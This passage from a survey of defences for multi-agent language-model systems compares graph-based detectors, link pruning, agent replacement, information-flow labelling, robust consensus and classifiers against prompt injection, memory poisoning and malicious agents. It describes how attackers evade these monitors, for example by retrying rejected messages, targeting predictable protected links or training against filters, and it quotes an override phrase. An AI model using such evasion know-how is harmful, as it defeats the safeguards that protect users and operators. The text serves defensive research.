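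*Dynamic Generation of Multi-LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a model to predict how well a group of agents will perform with a given set of links, which takes less compute than running the agents. The predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with measured performance. The model picked the best of five arrangements 78.4% of the time, or 72.8% for unfamiliar arrangements, compared with 20% for guessing. But overall performance is probably easier to predict than the effect of one hostile message.

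*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) shows how a substitute for a language model can fail. The researchers fitted a simple model to agents' decisions to hold back, stay or advance. It predicted decisions correctly in symmetric test situations, but in situations that arose when agents acted as a group, it predicted staying where the language model moved. The researchers corrected the simple model and tested it on 44 new group runs. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) similarly fits a small model to hundreds or thousands of real decisions before checking the group's behaviour.

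Without such a test, SAIGuard is better understood as an anomaly detector that examines each message together with its recipient and the surrounding agents. It can detect anomalies even if its forecasts are wrong, because a message may look unusual regardless of its effects. Removing the simulation lowered its F1 score by only 2.73 points.

Using a language model to predict consequences would be slower, and *DreamGuard* (2026) cites the high cost per action as a reason to look for alternatives. It may also be unreliable. *SafePred* (2026), which predicts the risks of actions by computer-using agents, reports that such a guardrail is limited by the quality of its reasoning and its safety policy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety and could reduce the number of tasks completed.

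### Choosing which links to check

Checking every message takes time and blocks some honest ones. Li and colleagues therefore rank the links between agents and check messages only on the most important links. Six of the features in their score come from the graph, such as the share of shortest paths that use a link. Two come from attack-free trial runs, in which the researchers remove a link or replace its messages with empty filler and measure how much accuracy falls.

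They tested the score on customer-service agents that each held different information, corrupting the messages on one link at a time. The 10% of links with the highest scores accounted for 33.9% of the successful attacks. When links were ranked by graph features alone, the top 10% accounted for 16.9%, hardly more than the 15.5% for links chosen at random. The shape of the graph was little help in finding the links that mattered without trial runs to establish which information the agents depended on.

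Li and colleagues then put a detector on the chosen links. Before delivery, the detector tested whether the recipient's other evidence supported the message's claims, and it replaced unsupported content with a neutral placeholder. Covering the chosen 20% of links prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for randomly chosen links and 34.0% for all links. Accuracy without an attack was 93.3% with the chosen links, 97.4% with the randomly chosen ones and 90.9% with every link. Checking only the chosen links took less work than checking every link and kept accuracy higher, but about two thirds of attacks got past the detector even when it checked every message.

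A fixed choice is also predictable. In the chain, ring and hub, attackers who knew which two links were protected succeeded 58.3% of the time. Drawing the two links at random from the top four before each run lowered their success rate to 47.8%.

### Holding back the action

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lets messages through but delays irreversible actions, such as sending an email outside the company. It labels sensitive material and copies the labels along the graph whenever an agent forwards, rewrites or summarises that material. For example, one agent might read a password from a file, a second rephrase the text and a third prepare an email. Each step can look harmless, but the email carries the label, so a fixed rule blocks it.

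Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the ASR from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from about 95% to 91%. When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels cross from one step to the next, the ASR rose to 22.8%, which shows that the links contributed to the reduction. The system added 3.7 language-model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. It also depends on complete records, because one missing link can separate the password from the email.

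Other systems enforce rules at similar points. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the events that led to an action and can block an email before it is sent. *Maris*, an add-on for the agent-building framework AG2, lets developers restrict what information particular agents share, for example by hiding patient data from a planner. *SafeClaw-R* (2026) requires a checking node before every working node in the graph. Covering every node matters because, as *SoK* points out, filtering one message does little if the same harm can come through another route.

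## What is done after an agent or message is flagged

The system can block a flagged agent from sending messages, block it from both sending and receiving, reject a single message, or repair the agent and keep it in the group. A wrong flag does more harm under some of these responses than others.

### Cutting links

G-Safeguard stops a flagged agent from sending. Wang and colleagues define the links for the next round as

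$$\mathcal{E}^{(t+1)} \leftarrow \mathcal{E}^{(t+1)} \setminus \{e_{ij} : i \in \tilde{\mathcal{V}}^{(t)}\}$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the link from agent $i$ to agent $j$, and $\tilde{\mathcal{V}}^{(t)}$ is the set of agents flagged in round $t$. The agent keeps its incoming links, so an infected agent can still read corrections from the others. A malicious agent can also keep reading, which is a problem if it has a tool for sending data out of the system. Wang and colleagues mention two alternatives, filtering the agent's text and warning the user.

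Miao and colleagues describe BlindGuard's pruning as bidirectional, but their formula and algorithm remove only a flagged agent's outgoing links. The algorithm also collects answers from all agents, including flagged ones, for the final vote. In a group of eight with three attackers, the attackers need to convince only two of the other five agents to win by five votes to three. If the system ignored the attackers' votes, they would need to convince three.

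Cutting links in both directions would stop a malicious agent from collecting information, but it would also block messages that could correct an infected agent.

### A wrongly flagged hub

The damage from a wrong flag depends on where the agent sits. Take eight agents and count the ordered pairs in which one agent's information can reach the other, directly or through others. There are 56 such pairs in both a star and a complete graph. After one wrong flag, the following remain:

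| Wrongly flagged agent | Outgoing links cut | All links cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any agent in a complete graph | 49 | 42 |
| Outer agent in a star | 49 | 42 |
| Hub of a star | 7 | 0 |

Suppose the hub of a star network is planning a picnic, and different outer agents know the forecast, the bus times and the budget. If the system cuts all the hub's links, no agent can combine these facts and the task stops. If it cuts only the outgoing links, the hub still receives the facts and could write the final plan itself, but it can't ask questions or assign jobs, so any step that depends on its instructions stops.

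When BlindGuard wrongly flagged a hub in the earlier example, the task continued because each agent could work out alone where an aristocratic fox hunter might live. Miao and colleagues found that in a random graph, a wrong answer could still spread by other paths after an early detection mistake.

False alarms do more harm in teams that divide the work because, as Li and colleagues point out, their agents combine evidence that no single agent holds in full. Li and colleagues run trials with a link removed, and an operator could also use these to estimate how much harm a false alarm on that link would do. The system could then cut a link automatically where the harm is small and ask a human where it is large. But a link the team depends on is also a good route for an attack, so missing an attack there does a lot of harm too.

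### The cost when nobody is attacking

As noted earlier, pruning hardly lowered accuracy in conversations without an attack. The full results from Miao and colleagues cover the CSQA test sets from both their prompt-injection and their memory-poisoning experiments (accuracy in per cent):

| Test set and defence | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt-injection set, none | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
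| Prompt-injection set, G-Safeguard | 90.0 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Prompt-injection set, BlindGuard | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Memory-poisoning set, none | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Memory-poisoning set, G-Safeguard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Memory-poisoning set, BlindGuard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

If BlindGuard kept its quota of three flags in this test, it silenced three harmless agents in every conversation, yet accuracy barely fell. That small loss would reflect the task more than the detector, because each agent could answer the question alone and the silenced agents could still vote. The test therefore gives little idea of how much a false alarm would harm a team whose members depend on one another.

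BlindGuard also added little time. Three rounds took 0.56 minutes instead of 0.53, nearly all of it spent running the language models themselves.

### Rejecting one message

SAIGuard discards only the suspicious message and asks the sender for a new one, so a false alarm requires only one extra call to a language model, and the hub of a star network stays connected. However, a malicious sender also gets another chance to write a message that passes. If a filter catches 99% of harmful messages, about SAIGuard's rate on PoisonRAG, five independent attempts would raise an attacker's chance of getting one through from about 1% to about 5%. An operator would need to limit retries and cut off senders whose messages keep getting flagged.

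### Treating infected agents differently

In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the developers of GUARDIAN, propose replacing attackers and correcting the agents those attackers have misled. They count an agent as infected if it is not an attacker, answered correctly at the start and answers wrongly in the current round. This definition includes agents that go wrong through their own reasoning and excludes any that were wrong from the start.

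In a preliminary experiment, attackers started spreading false content in one round, and the researchers then dealt with either the attackers alone or the infected agents as well. Leaving the infected agents in place raised the attack success rate (ASR) after three rounds by 11% under memory poisoning and 30% under tool attacks.

To tell the two apart, INFA-GUARD looks at how each agent's messages change. From round two onwards, it describes an agent by the embedding of its latest response, the difference from its previous response, and the average of all its responses so far. In the earlier picnic example, agent 5 attacked the food group by writing about buses, and agents 1 and 2 later joined in. Their numbers in round two would be:

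| Agent | Latest response | Change | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (infected) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 5 (attacker) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The latest responses are identical, but the change from earlier responses shows that agent 1 switched. An honest agent also switches when a good argument persuades it, so the network needs labelled examples to learn which changes are harmful.

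A graph neural network with different layers for early and late rounds processes these numbers, along with similar ones for the links. It gives each agent $i$ two probabilities, $P_{i,\mathrm{atk}}$ of being an attacker and $P_{i,\mathrm{inf}}$ of being infected. Training minimises the usual classification errors for both, plus a penalty weighted by 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{topo}} = \mathbb{E}\left[P_{i,\mathrm{inf}}\left(1-\max_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} P_{j,\mathrm{atk}}\right)^2\left(1-\max_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} P_{j,\mathrm{inf}}\right)^2\right]$$

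Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours. The penalty is large when an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours looks suspicious. Suppose an agent has an infection probability of 0.8, and its neighbours' highest attack and infection probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Its penalty is $0.8 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.41$. If one neighbour's attack probability rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.005.

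INFA-GUARD uses the same reasoning after training. If an agent looks infected but has no flagged neighbour, it clears the agent when the nearest known attacker is more than two links away and the agent's smoothed infection probability has risen by less than 0.05. Otherwise, it also flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour. If an apparently sound agent's infection probability rises by 0.05 or more, it flags that agent's most suspicious neighbour too.

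Zhou and colleagues justify these rules with a proof that every infected agent has a malicious or infected neighbour. The proof assumes that infection travels only along the links in the graph. But an agent could also pick up a false claim from a shared web page or make its own mistake, and INFA-GUARD might then wrongly treat a neighbour as the source.

### Replacement and correction

INFA-GUARD replaces each flagged attacker with a copy of the agent that has the lowest attack probability. The copy has that agent's model, role, memory and tools, and takes over the attacker's links. An infected agent stays in the conversation, but a language model rewrites its latest reply to remove harmful or misleading content.

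If the detector wrongly flagged the hub of a star network, replacing it with a copy of the agent rated safest would keep the network connected. But the new hub would have an outer agent's role and memory, so it might have the bus times but no information about coordinating the picnic. Copying an agent also gives its view more weight in a vote. If the detector mistook an attacker for the safest agent, it would replace flagged agents with copies of that attacker.

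The main tests used a random graph and two models, GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen3-235B. The table gives the ASR in per cent after three rounds:

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, none | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD | Qwen3-235B, none | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 58.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
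| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Memory poisoning, PoisonRAG | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

INFA-GUARD matched or beat G-Safeguard in every row of the table. On memory poisoning with GPT-4o-mini, the majority answer was correct in 96.7% of tasks with INFA-GUARD, 83.3% with G-Safeguard and 63.3% without a defence. In larger groups, INFA-GUARD lowered the attack success rate without retraining, from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50.

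Zhou and colleagues' explanation, that infected agents spread the attack in later rounds, fits the round-by-round results for tool attacks better than those for memory poisoning. After one round of memory poisoning with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 6.1% with INFA-GUARD and 17.3% with G-Safeguard. G-Safeguard's rate then rose by only 0.7 points, so later spread cannot explain most of the gap. For tool attacks, the gap grew from 3.1 points after one round to 11.0 after three, as INFA-GUARD's rate fell and G-Safeguard's rose.

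The rewriting step may account for much of the early advantage. The rewriting is done by GPT-4o, a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini agents, and its instructions include "Give the correct answer" and a warning that some agents may be malicious. If the ASR counts the rewritten replies, as the method's formula suggests, it partly measures how well GPT-4o answers the questions. G-Safeguard does not have GPT-4o's help. The results with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the agents in most of these tests, suggest that rewriting does not explain all of the advantage, since INFA-GUARD's rate on CSQA was still half of G-Safeguard's. On MMLU, though, the gain was under three points.

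Removing the replacement and rewriting steps raised INFA-GUARD's attack success rate to 12.9% and did more harm than removing any other part of the system, including any single refinement of the detector. The guard model used 7.2% as many input tokens and 9.3% as many output tokens as the agents. Zhou and colleagues do not report accuracy without an attack, so it is unknown how replacing or rewriting sound agents affects accuracy.

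Zhou and colleagues also tested AgentXposed, a system that questions agents to uncover hidden intentions. One mode removes a flagged agent and another tries to guide it back to the task, so the two responses can be compared more directly. Guiding gave the lower ASR in six of the ten combinations of attack and model, and removal in the other four. On GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, both raised the ASR, from 18.0% with no defence to 26.7% with guiding and 35.7% with removal, which suggests that neither response makes up for poor detection.

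### Cutting selected links or whole groups

*TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes high-risk links and isolates groups of compromised agents as the conversation develops. A graph neural network follows the agents' interactions over time and supplies two measures, node risk entropy for agents and edge attack conductivity for links. Judging by their names, the first concerns the risk at an agent and the second how easily an attack passes along a link.

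Removing one dangerous link can leave an agent's other links intact, so doing it by mistake may do less harm than wrongly silencing the agent. Isolating a group is more drastic. If eight agents are all linked to each other, separating four from the other four removes 16 of the 28 links. Any sound agents in the isolated group also lose contact with the agents most likely to correct them.

Huang and colleagues report that TopoSHIELD reduced toxicity by 58% with GPT-4o agents, with a task success rate above 90%. But normal agents rarely repeated toxic text in *NetSafe*, the earlier comparison of network shapes, so the result does not establish how well TopoSHIELD would contain a polite, plausible falsehood.

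### Limiting what links may carry

An operator can also restrict the system before any attack, to rely less on detection. Choosing a safer layout is one option, but Hagag and colleagues found no layout that was safest for every model. With Qwen3-VL on browser tasks, the star layout completed 37% of harmful requests, while the chain and mesh completed 20% to 21%. With Llama 70B, the mesh was the riskiest at 36%.

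Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, instead restrict messages and tools. They tested six agents that analyse financial documents: a coordinator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacks comprised 14 types of injection with 50 texts each, and the researchers combined four defences:

- Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed to it.
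- A filter at each agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages and looks for instructions hidden in data.
- Each agent can use only the tools its role requires. The infrastructure enforces this, so a prompt cannot override it.
- A monitor compares messages with a graph of permitted communication, an idea that Paul and Nandy take from SentinelAgent.

The table gives the share of successful attacks in per cent, by where the attack enters or what it targets:

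| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to the agents only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signatures | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Boundary filters | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Restricted tools | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Monitor | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. Averaging the columns, weighted by the number of attack types in each, gives 31.2% without the defences but 3.2% with them. Some of the smaller figures are also hard to reconcile with the design. Four types of attack went through messages between agents, with 50 texts each, which makes 200 attempts, and 1.2% of 200 is 2.4 successes. Averaging over repeated runs could produce such a figure, but Paul and Nandy do not mention repeated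 runs.

A larger problem is that the result for signatures appears inconsistent with Paul and Nandy's claim that they prevent three of the four attacks through messages. The fourth attack, which floods an agent with long text until it loses track of its instructions, succeeded 28% of the time without the defences. If signatures left that attack untouched, it alone would keep the average success rate across the four attacks at 7%, well above the reported 2.8%. Signatures also have the limit of authentication described earlier, because a compromised agent can validly sign a harmful message that it writes itself.

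The 4.2% figure is therefore weak evidence for how the combination would perform elsewhere. Paul and Nandy ran the tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, and used the highest attack success rate among the three. That choice is cautious, but the attack texts were refined only to get past the agents' instructions, not the four defences. Paul and Nandy also don't measure how well the system did its ordinary work with the defences on. They report that the defences add 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a workflow with 15 messages, and that the boundary filter has a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. If the filter checked each of those 15 messages once and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one message in about 30% of harmless workflows.

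Restricting tools has the clearest justification of the four because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If the retrieval agent can't run code, a hostile document can't make it do so. The agent can still misuse the tools it has, or get another agent to misuse its own. Restricting message formats works similarly. A link that accepts only a departure time can't carry an instruction to forward someone's email, although it can still carry the wrong time.

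Zhou and colleagues' tests show a similar limit in AgentSafe, which uses prompts to restrict access to sensitive data and check agents' identities. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSafe lowered the ASR of tool attacks from 67.5% to 12.0%. With Qwen3-235B, the ASR was 0.3% with AgentSafe, lower than the 3.7% with INFA-GUARD. But on CSQA, where the attacker only has to argue for a wrong answer, AgentSafe lowered the ASR with GPT-4o-mini from 59.3% to 55.6%.

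## Cross-checking neighbours in robot teams and sensor networks

Robots and sensors exchange measurements, or learned summaries of what they see, and neighbours often observe the same thing. If one of eight thermometers in a greenhouse reads 50 degrees and the other seven read much lower, those seven readings are evidence that it is wrong. Engineers have used such checks for decades, and some checks come with a proof of how many false reporters a given network can withstand. The detectors for language agents described so far have no such guarantee.

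### Dropping the extreme values

Suppose that each node in a network starts with a number and repeatedly replaces it with an average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. A single node that never changes its number can then pull all the others towards it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a rule called W-MSR that prevents this. The operator chooses $F$, the number of malicious nodes to guard against. In every round, each honest node does the following:

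1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it drops the $F$ largest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. Of the values below its own, it drops the $F$ smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose eight thermometers all receive each other's readings. Five are honest and read 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 degrees, while three malicious ones report 50. With $F = 3$ and equal weights, the honest values after one round are 12, 12.5, 13, 13.5 and 13.5. The false readings never enter an average, but they still raise the mean of the honest values from 12 to 12.9, because each honest node uses its three upper removals on them and so keeps its warmer honest neighbours while dropping cooler ones.

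Under W-MSR, honest values always stay within the range of their starting values, here 10 to 14. A malicious node can still steer the group within that range by picking a value and holding it. The rule also doesn't identify the malicious nodes.

### How many malicious nodes a network can withstand

Whether the nodes reach agreement depends on the links, even if their values stay in range. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two groups of four nodes, where each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to two nodes in the other. If one group starts at 10, the other at 14, and $F = 2$, every node drops both values from the other group, so the values never change, even though no node is malicious. Yet the network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it would take the removal of five nodes.

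What matters is whether some nodes hear from enough others outside their own group. A network is $(r, s)$-robust if, for every pair of non-empty groups with no node in common, at least one of these conditions holds:

- Every node in the first group has at least $r$ neighbours outside that group.
- Every node in the second group has at least $r$ neighbours outside that group.
- The two groups together contain at least $s$ nodes that each have at least $r$ neighbours outside their own group.

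A node's neighbours here are the nodes it receives values from. The theorem assumes that the network's links are fixed, every honest node uses W-MSR with parameter $F$, and at most $F$ nodes are malicious. Under these assumptions, the honest nodes reach resilient asymptotic consensus if and only if the network is $(F+1, F+1)$-robust. Resilient asymptotic consensus means that, whatever the starting values, the honest nodes' values approach one common value and never leave the range of the honest nodes' starting values.

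With three malicious nodes among eight, the network must be (4, 4)-robust. The complete graph meets this condition because at least one of any two separate groups has four members or fewer, so each member of that group has at least four neighbours outside it. No network of eight nodes can tolerate four malicious ones, because none is 5-robust.

The chain fails because its nodes have too few neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that every node in a (4, 4)-robust network must receive values from at least six others, and a node in a chain has at most two neighbours. With $F = 3$, each node would ignore every neighbour that disagreed with it, so no node would change its value, even without an attack. Guarding against only one malicious node would still require two neighbours per node, but the ends of a chain and the outer nodes of a star have only one, so the star fails too.

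The theorem assumes that a malicious node sends the same value to all its neighbours. If it can send different values to different neighbours, the honest nodes must form an $(F+1)$-robust network among themselves. In the complete graph of eight, three such attackers leave five honest nodes, which form a 3-robust network but need a 4-robust one, so the graph can withstand only two such attackers. Language agents that write separately to each receiver could lie in this way.

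Checking a network's robustness directly means checking every pair of groups of nodes. Eight nodes give 3,025 pairs, and each added node roughly triples the number. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient general method for this check, but they showed how to add nodes to a robust network while keeping it robust. A complete graph of eight nodes can still withstand three malicious nodes as it grows if each new node listens to at least seven existing ones.

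### Learning how neighbours' reports should agree

Discarding extreme values works when honest nodes measure roughly the same quantity, but two honest drones a hundred metres apart may see different things. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, therefore learn how similar two robots' reports should be, given their relative positions.

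Each robot compresses its view into a short list of numbers and sends it with a measure of uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how quantities vary together over space, learns from normal data how these lists depend on position. The receiver then considers three explanations for each report:

- *Truth*: the report fits the model and agrees with nearby reports as much as their positions would suggest.
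- *Plausible lie*: the report describes a scene that could exist, but one unrelated to what the neighbours see.
- *Implausible lie*: the report may be unlike any normal scene.

As a simplified example, suppose each report is one number with mean 0 and variance 1, and reports from two robots this close together should have a correlation of 0.9. If the robots report 1 and 1, the data are about 3.7 times as likely if both are truthful as if their reports are unrelated. If they report 1 and −1, the data are about 3,500 times as likely if the reports are unrelated as if both robots are truthful, even though neither value is unusual on its own. The receiver still can't tell which robot is lying, so it needs a third report.

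With more robots, the receiver considers combinations of explanations, such as "robot 4 is telling a plausible lie and the rest are truthful". Bayes' theorem gives each combination $h$ a probability, and the receiver's confidence in robot $j$ is the sum over the combinations in which $j$ is truthful:

$$c_i(j) = \sum_{h:\ j\text{ truthful}} P(h \mid \text{reports, positions})$$

The robots use a graph neural network to combine reports and decide what to do, not to detect attackers from outside. The confidence enters as a weight:

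$$f_i = \sigma\left(W_0 z_i + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \frac{c_i(j)}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}(i)||\mathcal{N}(j)|}}\, W_1 z_j\right)$$

Here $z_j$ is a sample from robot $j$'s report, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of robots in range of robot $i$, including $i$ itself, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. If every confidence is 1, this is an ordinary network layer. As the confidence for a robot approaches 0, so does the effect of its report.

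In the first experiment, six agents each saw a 9 × 9 patch of a small picture and had to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. At most one was an attacker. A *faulty* attacker sent aimless errors, and a *naive* one had learned to mislead a team without a filter. A *cautious* one also kept its messages within the normal range, while an *omniscient* one had trained against the filter itself. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

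| Filter | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0 | 74.2 | 50.2 | 54.9 | – |
| Each message judged alone | 74.5 | 72.7 | 73.3 | – | 54.0 |
| Cross-check with neighbours | 76.2 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |

Against the naive attacker, the cross-check added only two points to judging each message alone. It helped much more against the attacker that kept every message individually plausible, listed as omniscient in the second row and cautious in the third. Against that attacker, the message-only filter reached 54.0%, barely better than guessing, while the cross-check reached 73.5%. An attacker that knew about the cross-check did more damage, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that no filter can reliably catch an attacker that imitates honest messages closely enough.

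As with W-MSR, the operator has to set a maximum number of attackers. In groups of eight with three cautious attackers, accuracy was 70.7% when the filter allowed for three but 53.6% when it allowed for two. Allowing for three when there was only one lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so it is safer to set the limit too high than too low.

In the second experiment, six robots explored a grid, and one lied to get more of the area for itself. After 58 steps, an honest team had covered 71.9% of the area. A naive liar reduced coverage to 44.5%, about the same as for robots moving at random, and the filter raised it to 64.9%. With an omniscient liar, the filter raised coverage only from 52.6% to 56.5%.

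Mitchell and colleagues also tried taking the median of the neighbours' signals, which resembles dropping the extremes. This cut the honest team's coverage from 71.9% to 50.9%. Robots in different places had different things to report, so the median removed most of the honest information too.

### Malicious cars in shared perception

Connected cars can share what they detect, so that a driver turning left can learn about an oncoming car hidden behind a lorry. A compromised car could leave that oncoming car out of its reports or report one that isn't there. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, point out that keeping a single trust score per car can mask such a lie. A car that reports 19 objects correctly and omits one is still right 95% of the time, so its score stays high.

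Their system, SABER, keeps the general score but adds a separate one for suspicious pairs of a car and an object. A running total rises whenever a car fails to report a known object in its declared field of view, or reports one that matches no known object. It falls when the car's reports are in order, so an isolated mistake soon fades. If the total crosses a threshold set on attack-free drives, SABER compares the car's report with evidence from the other cars:

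$$v = dq + (1-d)(1-q), \qquad w = \lambda\,|2q-1|$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the car reports the object and 0 if it doesn't, and $q$ is the strength of the other cars' evidence that the object exists, from 0 to 1. The consistency $v$ measures how well the report agrees with that evidence, and $w$ is the weight it gets, with $\lambda$ a fixed multiplier. If the other cars' evidence strongly supports an object ($q = 0.9$) and a car omits it, $v$ is 0.1 and $w$ is $0.8\lambda$. If the evidence is evenly balanced ($q = 0.5$), $w$ is zero. A car's own reports never count towards the $q$ used to judge it, and its lowest pair score caps its overall trust.

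Liu and colleagues tested SABER on OPV2V, a collection of simulated driving scenes. Its largest gains in AUC over MATE, which pools evidence across objects, were 42.7 percentage points when cars shared lists of objects and 33.7 points when they shared learned features. When attackers reported nonexistent objects, SABER's detection rate was up to 96.40 points higher than that of ROBOSAC, an older method that compares random groups of cars with the receiver's own view, so ROBOSAC must have caught under 4% of attackers in that case. SABER assumes a single attacker, false data that persists for many frames, and an uncompromised receiving car.

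Several attackers are harder to handle than one because they can resemble each other and so appear to confirm each other's reports. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each car's features with both the group's features and the receiver's own view, which other cars cannot outvote. With four attackers, GLST kept an average precision of 0.69 on a lenient measure of detection. OPV2V scenes contain two to seven cars, so the four attackers may well have been a majority, though they did not coordinate.

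Even the receiver may be unreliable, since an attacker can feed false signals to its sensors. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the last trustworthy frame as the reference. Honest results from consecutive frames have a similarity of about 0.8, while attacked ones rarely exceed 0.3. In each suspicious frame, the method splits the cars into two groups and checks each group's combined result against the reference. With $k$ attackers, a random group contains none of them with probability about $2^{-k}$, so if a quarter of the checks succeed, there are probably two attackers. The method needed 2.5 checks per frame on average and restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack. It assumes the first frame is correct, and a lie that grew slowly enough might pass as ordinary change.

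### What carries over to language agents

Language agents could also benefit from checking a message against what others know, because a false claim can be plausible on its own. SABER's separate scores suggest that a detector could also score each claim separately. An agent that is right about the forecast, the budget and the food but lies about the bus times may look sound when a detector scores its whole response. Separate scores would expose the lie if other agents know the bus times and the system can recognise when two agents are talking about the same bus. Cars can match objects by position, but matching claims in free text is harder.

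The proof for W-MSR does not carry over to language agents in the same way. Eight agents estimating a delivery time could drop the highest and lowest estimates, but agents choosing a day to visit a park can't usefully average "Tuesday" and "Thursday" if the park is closed on Wednesday. Agents with different roles may have no shared quantity to compare, and nothing like physical distance predicts how much a programmer's code and a reviewer's comments should differ. Two robots linked by radio are close together and probably see similar things, whereas a designer often links two language agents because each knows something the other doesn't.

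The other difference is that language agents can persuade one another. A thermometer's reading stays the same when a neighbouring sensor reports a false value. The robots in the experiments by Mitchell and colleagues likewise send only encodings of their own observations and don't pass on what they hear. Under W-MSR, honest values do move, but a fixed rule limits how far. A language agent has no such limit and may adopt a false claim completely after reading one convincing message. It then appears to confirm the claim independently, although its only evidence came from the attacker. A cross-check should therefore run on the agents' first answers, as BlindGuard does, before persuasion shrinks the honest majority. *GroupGuard* (2026) criticises most defence research for looking at individual malicious agents and overlooking coordinated groups. Persuasion can produce something close to such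 a group even when the attacker controls only one agent.

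## Filters that read messages alone, and what the links add to them

A message-only filter needs only the text of one message, while the cross-checks in robot teams need reports from several senders at once. An operator can therefore install the filter on any link without knowing the rest of the graph. But some attacks between agents look harmless as text, and the filter can miss them. This is the main argument for graph detectors, though the tests of BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard do not establish how much of these detectors' success comes from the links.

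### Classifiers and judges

Safety classifiers sort text into harmful and harmless. Meta trained Llama Guard, a language model, to read a user's prompt or a chatbot's answer and name the kind of harm it contains, if any. OpenAI's Moderation service does a similar job. Prompt-injection classifiers such as Meta's PromptGuard detect only text meant to take control of the model reading it, such as "ignore your previous instructions".

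*GuardrailAgent* (2026), which introduces a competing filter, compares several of these on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. A filter succeeded if it flagged either the prompt or the chatbot's response. On jailbreaks found in the wild, Llama Guard 4 caught 54.0%, OpenAI Moderation 49.2% and the new filter 87.5%. Llama Guard 4 caught between 49% and 100%, depending on the kind of jailbreak. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless text, compared with 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for the new filter and 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation.

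An operator could therefore leave Llama Guard 4 switched on with little downside, but would need another defence as well. These tests used prompts to a chatbot. An agent that argues for a wrong answer to an exam question isn't attempting a jailbreak, so the detection rates may not carry over to messages between agents.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with instructions to assess a message. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges as guardrails that check an input or a proposed action before the agent goes ahead. They return a decision to allow or deny, a category of risk or an explanation. Sun and colleagues note that researchers mostly evaluate guardrails in isolation, so it is unclear whether agents behave more safely with them. Their system, TRIAD, can also return instructions for the agent to revise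 its plan, dropping the harmful part and keeping the rest of the task.

A judge can recognise hostile meaning in unfamiliar wording, but each check requires another call to a language model. Pan and colleagues object to using additional agents as defenders because of these extra calls, and add that an attacker can target the defenders too.

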